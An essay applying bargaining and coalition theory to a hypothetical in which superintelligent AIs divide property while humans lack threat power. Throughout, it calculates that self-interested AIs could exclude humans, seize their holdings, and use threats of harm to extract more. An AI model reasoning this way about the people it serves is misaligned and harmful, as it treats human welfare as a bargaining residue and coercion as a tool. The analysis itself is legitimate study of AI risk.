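# What bargaining and coalition theory predicts for a party with no threat power

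## What it means to have no threat power

Bargaining theory and coalition theory are the parts of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, that deal with how parties who do better together than apart divide the gain. Most textbook cases involve parties who need each other, such as a firm and its workers. In the harder case considered here, several AI systems settle among themselves who owns what. Each is far stronger than all humans combined, and they can make agreements with one another. Humans hold some property when the talks begin, and the question is what the standard models predict humans will have at the end.

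The predictions for humans depend on how weak they are, and in what way. A party has threat power if it can make others worse off by refusing, resisting or retaliating. A party without it may still end up with something by luck, because the stronger parties may not bother to take everything. A protected share is an amount that the stronger parties have a reason to leave with the weak party, and the models are useful mainly for finding out when such a reason exists.

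### Four ways of being powerless

People who call a party powerless may mean that it contributes nothing, has no veto, has no defence, or cannot retaliate. These conditions usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

A party that contributes nothing can still have threat power. For example, a state might belong to a fishing treaty but send no boats or money, so it adds nothing to the catch. Yet the treaty has no force without the state's signature, its coast is well fortified, and its navy could sink the other members' fleets.

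A partner in a law firm that decides by majority vote is in a different position. She brings in clients, has savings that her colleagues cannot reach, and knows enough about the firm's taxes to ruin it. But she has no right of refusal, because the others can adopt a new split of the profits over her objection.

A small country with nuclear submarines and almost no army cannot resist seizure. A neighbour could occupy it within hours, but the country would then destroy the neighbour's capital in retaliation. The country may also export an ore that the region needs and hold a veto in the regional customs union, but neither would slow the invasion.

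For example, a clockmaker in a town without courts might make a part that nobody else can make, sell only to buyers he accepts, and keep his money in a vault that no one else can open. If a customer cheats him, he can refuse the next order, but he cannot retaliate by doing the customer any further harm.

A party with no threat power lacks all four. Refusal hurts the others only if they need the party's work or consent. The party can resist only if it has a way to defend itself, and it can retaliate only if it has a way to harm the others.

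### Players, coalitions and worth

A player is a party that makes choices and has a stake in the outcome. Humanity counts as one player here, on the generous assumption that humans act together. A coalition is any group of players that can act together, and the grand coalition contains everyone. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total that its members can secure for themselves without the other players. A single number is enough because the models assume transferable payoff, which means that players can pass gains to one another one for one, as they can with money. AIs might use computing power or energy instead.

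*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) represents a coalitional game as a pair (N, v), which contains only the set of players N and the worth function v. Past promises, legal titles and moral claims affect the result only if they change what some coalition can secure. A bargaining problem likewise has only two parts, the outcomes the parties could agree on and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

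Two kinds of player matter for the human case. A null player adds zero to every coalition it joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i.

A dummy player adds to every coalition exactly what it can secure alone:

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}) for every coalition S without i.

A null player is therefore a dummy who can secure nothing. (Experimenters use "dummy" more loosely, for a recipient with no decision to make.)

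A result from one of these models, such as "the humans get zero", can be read as a forecast or as advice to an arbitrator. As a forecast, it means that the AIs have no reason within the model to leave the humans anything, though a generous AI could still prove it wrong. An arbitrator who took it as advice would conclude that giving the humans nothing is fair. That conclusion requires a moral premise, such as that reward should follow contribution, so someone can accept the forecast without accepting the advice.

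A forecast based on rational outcomes can fail because the players may not reach them. Garrido-Merchán writes that game theory specifies what a rational outcome is, while reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward, specifies a procedure by which an agent could arrive at one. Garrido-Merchán also collects theorems showing that certain learners who adapt without knowing each other's payoffs are not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Anyone who uses a model of rational division to forecast what superintelligent AIs will do is therefore assuming that they will reach the outcome the model describes for capable, well-informed agents.

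### Three AIs and a human holding of 10

This report uses one example throughout. Three AIs produce 20 each if they work alone, 60 if any two work together, and 100 if all three do. Humans add nothing to output but hold property worth 10.

Those figures do not fully define the game, because they do not specify who controls the 10 if the agreement excludes the humans. If the humans' holding is secure, they are a dummy player with a worth of 10. If the AIs can take it without losing anything, the humans are a null player. In the second case, only the three AIs together can be sure of the 10, since one or two of them might have to fight the rest for it.

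| Coalition | Worth if the human holding is secure | Worth if the AIs can seize it freely |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 10 | 0 |
| One AI | 20 | 20 |
| One AI and humans | 30 | 20 |
| Two AIs | 60 | 60 |
| Two AIs and humans | 70 | 60 |
| Three AIs | 100 | 110 |
| Everyone | 110 | 110 |

The total is 110 in both columns. Seizure only moves wealth, so efficiency is no argument against free seizure unless taking the property destroys some of it or disturbs something else. The two columns differ because of an assumption about force or law that the modeller made before any bargaining started. A model that begins from the left-hand column already assumes that the humans have their property, so it is not evidence that they would keep it.

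The example also shows why output is a poor guide to bargaining position. If the AIs can still seize the humans' holding of 10 but cannot pool their work without a human signature, perhaps because humans hold a cryptographic key, the three AIs alone make 20 each and take the 10, for a total of 70. With the humans, the total is 110, so the humans add 40 to the grand coalition even though they produce nothing. If no signature is needed but the humans could destroy 30 of the AIs' output, the three AIs can be sure of only 80 by themselves, and human cooperation is worth 30 to them. Whether the humans would carry out such a threat is a separate question. Neither the 40 nor the 30 depends on the humans being able to defend their holding.

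Total powerlessness is an assumption, and each part of it needs testing. Humans might contribute something, and people disagree about whether AIs would respect human property to protect their own.

### Hume's creatures

The problem predates game theory. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful, and he tested the claim by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat without asking who owned it. Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so inferior in body and mind that they could neither resist nor retaliate.

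Hume thought humans would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but not bound by justice. The creatures could keep property only with their masters' permission, and human compassion and kindness would be the only check on the masters. In the case of the AIs, humans are in the creatures' position.

Hume mentions the lack of defence and the lack of retaliation separately, and the lack of a veto follows from his remark about permission. His creatures obey commands, so they may well do useful work, but that work does not help them. If the masters can compel the labour, they can secure its product without the creatures' agreement, so the creatures add no worth by agreeing. A productive slave can therefore be a null player, even though the idle treaty member with a veto is not. So even if humans turned out to be useful to AIs, that would give them bargaining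 power only to the extent that AIs could not extract the benefit by force.

In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier notes that Hume describes the weak creatures' position in social-sounding words, such as command, obedience and tenure, but denies that they live in a society with their masters. On this reading, true society includes only rough equals, whose interests help determine the conventions from which duties of justice arise, and the weak live under rules they did not help shape.

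Hume applies his thought experiment to animals, American Indians and women. He says the description plainly fits animals. Europeans, he says, were tempted by their superiority to imagine that it also fitted American Indians, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". This counts against relying on gentle usage, because the duty of humanity was supposed to hold even where justice did not. It also suggests that the strong are poor judges of who is powerless. Hume writes that men have the bodily force to maintain a tyranny over women if they stay united, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy". He credits women's charm, which is a dated explanation, but the case better supports the idea that a party too weak to withstand a united opponent may do better if that opponent can be divided.

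### Gauthier's bargainers

The philosopher David Gauthier built a full moral theory on a similar basis in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As a contractarian, he holds that moral rules are those that self-interested, rational people would agree to because each gains from the agreement. The parties know who they are and what they own, and the theory does not assume that they care about one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, theories of this type require each party to be able to contribute to the joint product or at least threaten to destabilise it, because everyone included must be able to benefit from the inclusion of everyone else. A party that can do neither falls outside the rules of justice. Hume's creatures were excluded because they could not resist or take revenge, but under this requirement a harmless party can qualify if the others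 need its cooperation.

Gauthier's arithmetic shows how much hangs on admission. In a revision of 2013 he measured each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could possibly gain from cooperation:

proportionate gain = (payoff − payoff with no share of the benefits) ÷ (payoff with all of the benefits − payoff with no share of them).

The parties should choose the outcome in which the smallest of these proportions is as large as possible. In the running example, cooperation raises the AIs' output from 60 to 100, a gain of 40. If only the three AIs bargain, each gets a third of the gain and ends with 33⅓. If the humans join, with a secure 10 and an equal claim on the gain, each of the four parties gets a quarter of it, so the AIs end with 30 each and the humans with 20. Including the humans takes 3⅓ from each AI and gives it nothing in return, so a contract for mutual advantage leaves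 the humans out. The formula then no longer applies to them, because their possible gain is zero and their proportion becomes zero divided by zero.

Gauthier has a rule that might protect at least the original 10, but the self-interested case for it does not apply to AIs. He requires the parties to start from holdings that they did not obtain by making others worse off, a condition he adapts from John Locke. *An Analysis of Gauthier's Reasoning about Morals* quotes his book's claim that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". In this theory, rights are the basis of the agreement, not something the parties bargain over. The self-interested case for the condition is that people who were robbed before the talks will not keep to the terms afterwards, and AIs do not need the humans to keep to them.

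Critics have long objected that the theory abandons people with severe disabilities, and most replies leave the entry condition alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lawrence Becker's argument that many disabled people already contribute or could do so with accommodation, and that an insurance scheme could cover the rest. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers count the trust that dependent people place in others as a contribution, since trust makes agreements easier to enforce. Both replies try to show that the excluded party was a contributor all along. Neither applies easily to humans among AIs. Insurance on equal terms appeals to people who do not yet know whether they will need it, but an AI knows that it is not a human. Human trust makes enforcement easier only where the AIs would otherwise have to enforce something against humans.

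Cohen (2016) is more hopeful. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics, or Gauthier, sometimes suggest. On this view, it can support equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. Cohen also accepts that some beings may have more standing than others. Humans would presumably have less standing in an agreement among superintelligent AIs.

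## The core and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory has two standard ways of dividing what a group makes together. The core consists of the divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what that player adds. The two can give strong players very different shares, but both give zero to a null player, meaning one who adds nothing to any coalition.

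In the simplest case, the humans own nothing. As before, one AI makes 20, two make 60 and three make 100.

### The core

Let xᵢ be what player i receives, and let x(S) be the total that the members of coalition S receive. A division is in the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

A division is in the core if the players hand out exactly what they make together and every coalition gets at least what it could secure alone. A division that gives two of the AIs 55 between them is outside the core, because those two could leave and make 60.

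A null player i gets exactly zero in every core division, and the proof takes three lines:

1. Player i can secure v({i}) = 0 alone, so xᵢ ≥ 0.
2. The other players can secure v(N) without i, so together they receive at least v(N).
3. The whole sum is v(N), which leaves nothing for i, so xᵢ = 0.

By the same reasoning, no player in the core can receive more than v(N) − v(N without i), the amount the grand coalition's value would fall if player i left. For a dummy player, this limit equals what the player can secure alone, so a dummy gets exactly that amount.

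In the example the humans get 0. Each pair of AIs must receive at least 60 of the 100, so the third AI can have at most 40. Any split that gives each AI between 20 and 40 passes the test, including 40, 40 and 20. The AIs therefore have plenty to argue about, but they have no reason to argue about the humans. (Some games, including many majority votes, have no core division at all.)

### The Shapley value

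The Shapley value picks out a single division. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever it adds to the coalition already present. A player's Shapley value is the average of these additions over all possible orders:

Shᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S without i, n is the number of players and |S| is the number of members of S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

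The first AI to arrive adds 20, the second adds 40 and the third adds 40. Each AI is equally likely to be first, second or third among the AIs, so its value is (20 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3 = 33⅓. The humans add nothing whenever they arrive, so their value is 0. Garrido-Merchán pairs this calculation with credit assignment in reinforcement learning, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward.

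Averaging over orders of arrival may look arbitrary, but Lloyd Shapley gave a deeper justification in 1953. He proved that only one rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the payoffs add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
- **Additivity:** if the same players play two games, each player's payoff from the combined game is the sum of its payoffs from the two.
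- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

The proof builds every game out of simple ones. In a unanimity game, a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of some team T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team add nothing, so they get zero by the null-player axiom, and the team members split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, so additivity extends the result to all games. The running example is 20 times the unanimity game for each AI, plus 20 times the one for each pair of AIs, minus 20 times the one for all three. The last term is negative because the singles and pairs add up to 120 and the real total is 100. Each AI therefore gets 20 + 10 + 10 − 6⅔, which is 33⅓ again. The humans belong to none of the teams, so they get zero by the null-player axiom alone.

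### Who can take the 10

If the humans again have their holding of 10, and it is secure, they are a dummy player. In the core they get at least 10 and at most 110 − 100 = 10. They add 10 whenever they arrive, so their Shapley value is also 10. The AIs' Shapley values stay at 33⅓ each.

If the AIs can seize the holding freely, the three can secure 110 alone. The humans become a null player and get zero under both concepts. The third AI to arrive now adds 50, so each AI's Shapley value rises to 36⅔.

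The humans' outcome is the same whether seizure takes three AIs or two. Suppose any two AIs can take the 10 at no cost, so that a pair is worth 70. The humans still add nothing to any coalition, and each AI's Shapley value is still (20 + 50 + 40) ÷ 3 = 36⅔. The core is also still non-empty. The three pairs must receive at least 70 each, or 210 in total, and because each AI belongs to two pairs, the pairs' shares of the 110 add up to 220.

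The results of both concepts therefore depend on what the modeller assumed about property when specifying the worth function, and neither concept justifies that assumption. Someone who expects AIs to respect human property has to explain separately why a coalition of AIs could not take it, and legal title explains this only if somebody can enforce it against them. If seizure were costly, the worths would change again.

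### Null players and replaceable players

A player can be useful and still get zero in the core. Suppose one data centre and two identical power stations each have a different owner. The data centre produces 1 if at least one station supplies it, and otherwise nobody can produce anything. The core contains only the division that gives the data centre 1 and each station 0, because the data centre and either station can produce the full 1 without the other station.

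The Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A station adds 1 only if it arrives after the data centre and before its rival, which happens in one of the six orders. The data centre adds 1 whenever it does not arrive first, which happens in four.

Each station is replaceable, but neither is a null player, and their owners can improve their position by merging. The data centre then needs the merged firm, so the core allows any split of the 1, and the Shapley value gives each side half. A null player can't gain this way, because merging with it adds nothing to what its partner could already secure. The effect of merging matters for the assumption that humanity acts as one player. If AIs needed some service that many humans could supply separately, individual humans would be in the position of the power stations, and only humans who bargained together could expect a good price.

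The core and the Shapley value can also disagree about human property. Suppose the humans cannot defend their 10 alone, but any one AI can defend it for them. The three AIs together can take it, because no AI is left to defend it. The humans add 0 if they arrive first, 10 if they join one AI, 10 if they join two, and 0 if they join all three. Their Shapley value is the average of these four amounts, 5. The core gives them 0, because the three AIs can secure the full 110 without them.

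Zero is a safer forecast than the Shapley value of 5, because the 5 is an average that includes situations in which the AIs have not yet joined forces, and the AIs in this example can make agreements with one another. To get more than zero, the humans would need something that kept at least one AI out of such an agreement, much as Hume thought women could break up the confederacy of men.

### The null-player axiom as a choice

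The rule that a player who adds nothing should get nothing is a separate axiom that does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and additivity, and people can reject it. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, point out that it conflicts with John Rawls's view that the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on their output, and with theories that base claims on need or membership. It would also justify excluding unemployed people from social security. These are objections to using the axiom to decide what players should get. They do not make it a worse forecast of what AIs would do, since an AI that could leave with the whole 110 can do so whether or not the humans have a good claim.

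*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) changes the fourth axiom to give zero to nullifying players instead of null players. A nullifying player reduces the worth of any coalition it joins to zero. With this change, the only rule that satisfies all four axioms is equal division, in which everyone gets v(N) ÷ n, so the humans would get 25 of the 100.

A short proof uses different building blocks, games in which one coalition T is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Any coalition that includes a player outside T is worth 0, so outsiders are nullifying and get zero. Unless T contains everyone, the grand coalition is worth 0 too, and the interchangeable members of T also get zero. There is something to share only when T is the grand coalition, and then everyone is in the same position. Any game is a sum of games of this kind, so only v(N) matters. Van den Brink and Funaki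 (2025), in *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution*, review several other rules that come from changing the building blocks in this way.

The humans in the example are not nullifying, so the new axiom does not apply to them. They get 25 because the new set of axioms does not distinguish them from the AIs once the grand coalition has formed.

An older rule, equal surplus division, depends more on what people own. Each player keeps what it can secure alone, and everyone shares the rest equally. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, showed that this rule follows when the fourth axiom gives a dummifying player exactly its stand-alone worth. Such a player prevents cooperation but does not stop anyone from producing alone. When the humans' holding is secure, the four players can get a total of 70 separately, which leaves 40 to share. The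 humans end with 20 and each AI with 30, the same figures that Gauthier's formula gave when it included the humans.

### Mixed rules

A compromise is to take a weighted average. The egalitarian Shapley values, which Reinoud Joosten introduced in 1996, give weight 1 − ε to the Shapley value and weight ε to equal division:

payoff of i = (1 − ε) × Shᵢ(v) + ε × v(N) ÷ n.

With 90 per cent weight on the Shapley value and 10 per cent on equal division, a null player among four gets a tenth of a quarter of the total. The humans therefore get 2.5 of the 100, and each AI gets 32.5. The humans' payoff also grows with the economy, whereas a null player's Shapley value stays at zero. If the AIs' output doubled, the humans would get 5.

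Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, trace this difference to monotonicity. Under the Shapley value, a player's payoff cannot fall unless its own contributions fall, whatever happens to the total. The mixtures guarantee this only if the total does not fall either. The mixtures with ε between 0 and 1 are the only values that satisfy this weaker guarantee along with efficiency, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and a version of symmetry.

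Nowak and Radzik (1994), in *A Solidarity Value for n-Person Transferable Utility Games*, proposed the solidarity value, under which members who contribute more than average support their weaker partners. When players arrive in random order, each newcomer receives the average of all the members' marginal contributions to the coalition it has just joined, whereas the Shapley value gives the newcomer its own marginal contribution.

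Humans without property contribute 0 whenever they arrive, but they receive the average contribution of all the coalition's members, themselves included. If they arrive first, they get 0. If they join one AI, which contributes 20, they get 10. If they join two AIs, which contribute 40 each, they get 26⅔. If they arrive last, the three AIs contribute 40 each and the humans get 30. The average over the four positions is 16⅔, which is two thirds of an equal share.

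This table gives the human payoff when the total is 110. Seizable property works as in the original example, where only the three AIs together can be sure of the 10.

| Rule | Human holding secure | AIs can seize it freely |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 0 |
| 90/10 mixture | 11.75 | 2.75 |
| Equal surplus division | 20 | 12.5 |
| Solidarity value | 21.9 | 18.5 |
| Equal division | 27.5 | 27.5 |

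Under the 90/10 mixture, secure property is worth 9 to the humans, and the egalitarian part of the rule is worth at most 2.75. If the humans lost their property rights, the mixture would need to put about 36 per cent of its weight on equal division to bring them back to 10. Property rights stop mattering only under full equal division.

### The axioms of 2025 and 2026

*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) replaces the null-player axiom with a guarantee that a null player receives ε times the average payoff. The only rule that satisfies this guarantee along with efficiency, symmetry and linearity is the mixture with the same ε. Feys describes the guarantee as the skeleton of a guaranteed minimum, but the axioms do not determine how large the minimum should be. Someone has to choose ε, and if ε = 0, a null player receives nothing.

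Feys also measures the distances between the rules. In four-player games, 99.6 per cent of the solidarity value's squared distance from the Shapley value lies in the direction of equal division, compared with about 38 per cent for equal surplus division. The solidarity value is therefore very close to a mixture with a large ε, although it comes from a different idea. For teams of any fixed size, the weight on equal division approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

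Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues weaken the axiom further with a condition called null player neutrality. When a game in which player i is null is added to an existing game, player i's payoff may change, but the change may depend only on how much the new game adds to the grand coalition's worth. With efficiency, linearity and symmetry, the condition allows every mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, including those with ε below 0 or above 1.

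If ε is negative, the null player's payoff is negative. At ε = −0.1, the humans, who contribute nothing to the group, would owe the AIs 2.5. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues note that an older condition rules this out by requiring that a null player's payoff not be negative when the group's total is not negative. Protecting null players therefore requires a separate axiom that excludes negative payoffs, in addition to dropping the rule that they get nothing.

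In *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025) prove that every efficient, linear and symmetric rule is the Shapley value of an altered game. In the altered game, each coalition's worth is multiplied by a number that depends only on the coalition's size, and that number is 1 for the grand coalition.

The 90/10 mixture gives humans the Shapley value of an altered game, in which the worth of every coalition smaller than the grand coalition is multiplied by 0.9. In that game the three AIs can make only 90 without the humans, so the humans add 10 when they arrive last. This happens in a quarter of the orders, which gives them 2.5. A related rule, the discounted Shapley value, reduces a coalition's worth for each absent player. With a discount factor of 0.9 per absent player, it gives the humans about 4.3.

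### Who would keep to such a rule

People with no stake in the outcome may well like these rules. In an experiment in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2022) had impartial observers divide money among other people, different combinations of whom produced different surpluses. A mixture of equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. An arbitrator with such views could give the humans a share if it could also make the AIs accept the ruling.

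In *On Convex Combinations of Two Values*, Nowak and Radzik (1996) give an example with two players who can make 3 together, while the first can make 1 alone and the second nothing. The Shapley value is (2, 1) and the solidarity value is (1.75, 1.25). They write that the players could accept the solidarity value if they have friendly relations that the worth function leaves out, but doubt that it suits purely economic models. A party that hopes for the solidarity value therefore depends on the strong player's goodwill, which the rule does not create.

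Self-interested AIs would have no reason to stay in a coalition with the humans. Under the 90/10 mixture without human property, the three AIs get 97.5 together, but they can secure 100 by excluding the humans. The division is therefore outside the core, as is any other division that gives a null player a positive amount. Each AI would gain only five sixths of a unit from exclusion, so a modest loss from excluding the humans could cancel the gain, but the basic model includes no such loss.

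Van den Brink and colleagues describe a negotiation in which selfish players arrive at the mixture. The players first bid for the right to make a proposal, and the winner pays the others what it bid. The winner then offers each of them a payment, and they accept or refuse in turn. A single refusal defeats the offer. If that happens in the first round, then with probability 1 − ε the proposer leaves with what it can make alone and the others continue negotiating. With probability ε the talks collapse, and nobody gets anything beyond the bids already paid. Later rounds have no risk of collapse.

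If the grand coalition's worth is not negative and each player adds at least its stand-alone worth to any coalition it joins, optimal play at every stage produces the mixture with weight ε on equal division. With ε = 0.1, a human refusal in the first round creates a one-in-ten chance of destroying the whole 100, so the humans can cause an expected loss of 10 even though they have no output to withhold.

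The humans get their 2.5 because the rules of the negotiation include them and let their refusal endanger everyone else's income. This is a veto, which gives them threat power. The AIs could hold the same talks without the humans, with the same chance of collapse after a refusal, and each AI would then get 33⅓ instead of 32.5.

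## Nash bargaining and the role of threats

In the negotiation that van den Brink and colleagues describe, the humans got 2.5 because they could make the talks fail by refusing. The mathematician John Nash built a theory of bargaining around this power to refuse. In his theory, what each party gets depends on what would happen to everyone without a deal, so a party that adds nothing can do well or badly, depending on what the others can do without its consent.

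### Nash's problem and his solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate in more than one way, but neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. According to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Nash did this work for an undergraduate course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed.

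Each possible deal gives each party some utility, a number that measures how much the party wants that deal. Nash required a solution to meet four conditions. The parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount. If deals the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same. Finally, the choice does not depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utility scale.

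Only one solution satisfies all four axioms. If the disagreement point gives the parties d₁ and d₂, they choose the deal with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The next step is to add imaginary deals until the set is a symmetric square with one side along the line where gains add up to 2. The only efficient deal in the square that gives both parties the same gain is (1, 1), so it is the solution there. It is still available when the imaginary deals are removed, so it is also the solution of the original problem.

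In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Under the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a larger product of gains. If they could pay each other in money, with each unit worth one unit of utility to both, Bill would give only the book, take the same three things and pay Jack 9, so each would gain 9. Whenever parties can transfer payoff one for one, the Nash solution gives each party its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the gain.

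### Payment for consent

With more than two parties, the usual extension of Nash's solution maximizes the product of all their gains. Suppose again that the humans own nothing and that the three AIs can make 100 together. The humans' payoff then depends entirely on what happens if the talks fail.

| If the talks fail | Humans get | Each AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can produce anything | 25 | 25 |
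| Each AI works alone and makes 20 | 10 | 30 |
| The three AIs carry on together | 0 | 33⅓ |

In the top row, there is no output unless all four parties sign. The humans get a quarter of the output, although they add nothing to it, because their signature is as necessary as any other. In the bottom row, the AIs already have the full 100 without a deal, so there is no gain to share. Nash (1950) left this case out because he considered only problems in which both sides could gain. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, include it by choosing the efficient outcome that gives nobody less than the disagreement point, which here is 100 for the AIs and 0 for the humans.

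The Nash solution therefore gives a party a share because its consent is needed, whereas the Shapley value bases the share on what the party contributes. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, calculate what consent is worth in a model of bribery. One official can approve or block the projects of a large number of firms all at once, but earns nothing from the projects themselves. The official can expect about a quarter of the total profit in bribes. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42 per cent between them. If either can approve alone, they get only a twelfth between them, because each can undercut the other.

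The figure of 25 is also based on the assumption that each party values every extra unit equally. If the humans' utility were the square root of what they receive, the Nash solution would give them about 14.3 and each AI about 28.6. A party that cares most about its first few units has more to lose from failed talks, so it settles for less.

### Smaller coalitions

With four parties, the product formula used for the table's top two rows does not account for deals that two or three AIs could make among themselves. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, call a coalition ineffective if it can get its members no more than the disagreement point. In the standard many-player problem, every coalition smaller than the grand coalition is ineffective, so every player has a veto.

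The Nash bargaining solution can be far from what players will accept. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with three players, two of whom can do a lot for the others while the third can do very little. The Nash solution gives the two useful players 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The two useful players could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have no reason to accept the Nash solution.

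Ray and Vohra restore the role of smaller coalitions by choosing the division with the largest product from only those that no coalition could improve on for all its members. If the three AIs can threaten to leave and split their 100 in any way they like, the humans get zero, as they do in the core.

The humans do better under a stricter version. Ray and Vohra argue that a breakaway coalition should have to follow the same bargaining rule as the grand coalition. The three AIs could then threaten only to leave and split equally, for 33⅓ each, and any two could threaten only to leave with 30 each. If the disagreement point is what each player makes alone, the solution gives the AIs 33⅓, 30 and 28⅓, and the humans 8⅓. The AI with 33⅓ would gain nothing from an equal split, so it does not join a breakaway. But the humans lose this protection if the AIs can agree on an unequal split, because all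 three AIs could then gain by dividing the humans' 8⅓ among themselves.

### A rival solution

Economists have disputed Nash's axiom about unavailable deals more than his others. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replace it with the requirement that a party should not lose when the possibilities improve in its favour. Their four axioms also lead to a unique solution. Like Gauthier, they measure each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could gain, and their solution makes these proportions equal.

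The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ even when the humans have a veto. Suppose that the AIs bargain as one bloc over a total of 100, that nothing happens without human consent, and that the humans have no use for more than 20. The Nash solution gives the humans the full 20. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 16⅔, because it gives each side the same fraction of its best possible result, in this case five sixths, so the humans' modest needs reduce their share.

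If the AIs can carry on alone, however, both solutions give the humans zero, because the AIs will not accept less than the 100 they can get alone and the total to divide is only 100. Any other rule that never gives a party less than its disagreement payoff gives the same result.

### Choosing threats

Nash (1950) assumes that neither party can affect the other without consent, which excludes robbery. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. Each side first commits to a threat, which is an action it will take if the talks fail, and chooses it for its effect on the final deal. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the 1950 solution.

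With transferable payoffs, this becomes simple arithmetic. Let σ be the largest total the two sides can reach together, and let π₁ and π₂ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. The first side ends with its disagreement payoff plus half the gain:

π₁ + ½(σ − π₁ − π₂) = ½σ + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between π₁ and π₂ matters. The first side therefore chooses the threat that maximises its lead over the second, and the second side tries to keep that lead small. Let δ be the value of this contest, which is the lead the first side can guarantee whatever the second side does. The final payoffs are

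(σ + δ)/2 for the first side and (σ − δ)/2 for the second.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the formula with two hot-dog vendors. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Their highest combined earnings are $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. If the talks fail, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100, so δ is 200. The solution gives them $440 and $240. The second vendor earns only $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $160 to stay away from the beach.

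Other theorists handled threats differently, but the choice of method matters little here. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) reports that all the major solutions, including those of John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same result for two players with transferable payoffs.

### Seizure and harm

Unlike the second vendor, humans with no threat power have no move that hurts the other side. Suppose the three AIs act as one bloc, the humans hold property worth 10, and the AIs have up to three options if talks fail.

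| What the AIs do | AIs | Humans | AIs' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the humans alone | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Seize the holding freely | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Harm the humans | 99 | −50 | 149 |

The largest joint total, σ, is 110. Because the humans have no moves, δ is the largest lead the AIs can choose. If the AIs can only leave the humans alone, δ is 90 and the humans keep their 10. If seizure is the strongest threat, δ is 110 and the humans get (110 − 110)/2 = 0. If the AIs can also harm the humans, δ is 149, so the AIs get 129.5 and the humans get −19.5.

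The AIs do not want to carry out the harm, which would leave them with 99 when they could have had 110. The threat is useful because both sides want to avoid the harm. Avoiding it raises the joint total from 49 to 110, and the formula gives each side half of the 61 gained. The humans therefore give up their whole holding plus another 19.5 to avoid ending at −50.

Harm is a stronger threat than seizure as long as the humans lose more from it than the AIs do. The humans lose 50 more under harm than under seizure, and the AIs lose 11 more. If the AIs lost more than 50, they would threaten seizure instead and the humans would get 0.

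The Shapley value can be even worse for the humans. If each side's worth is set at what it can secure against the worst the other side can do, the humans can secure only −50 alone, and their Shapley value is −25. This method ignores the damage a threat does to the party making it, a weakness that Kohlberg and Neyman point out Shapley had noticed. Nash's formula includes that damage, which is 11 for the AIs, and raises the humans' result by half of it, or 5.5.

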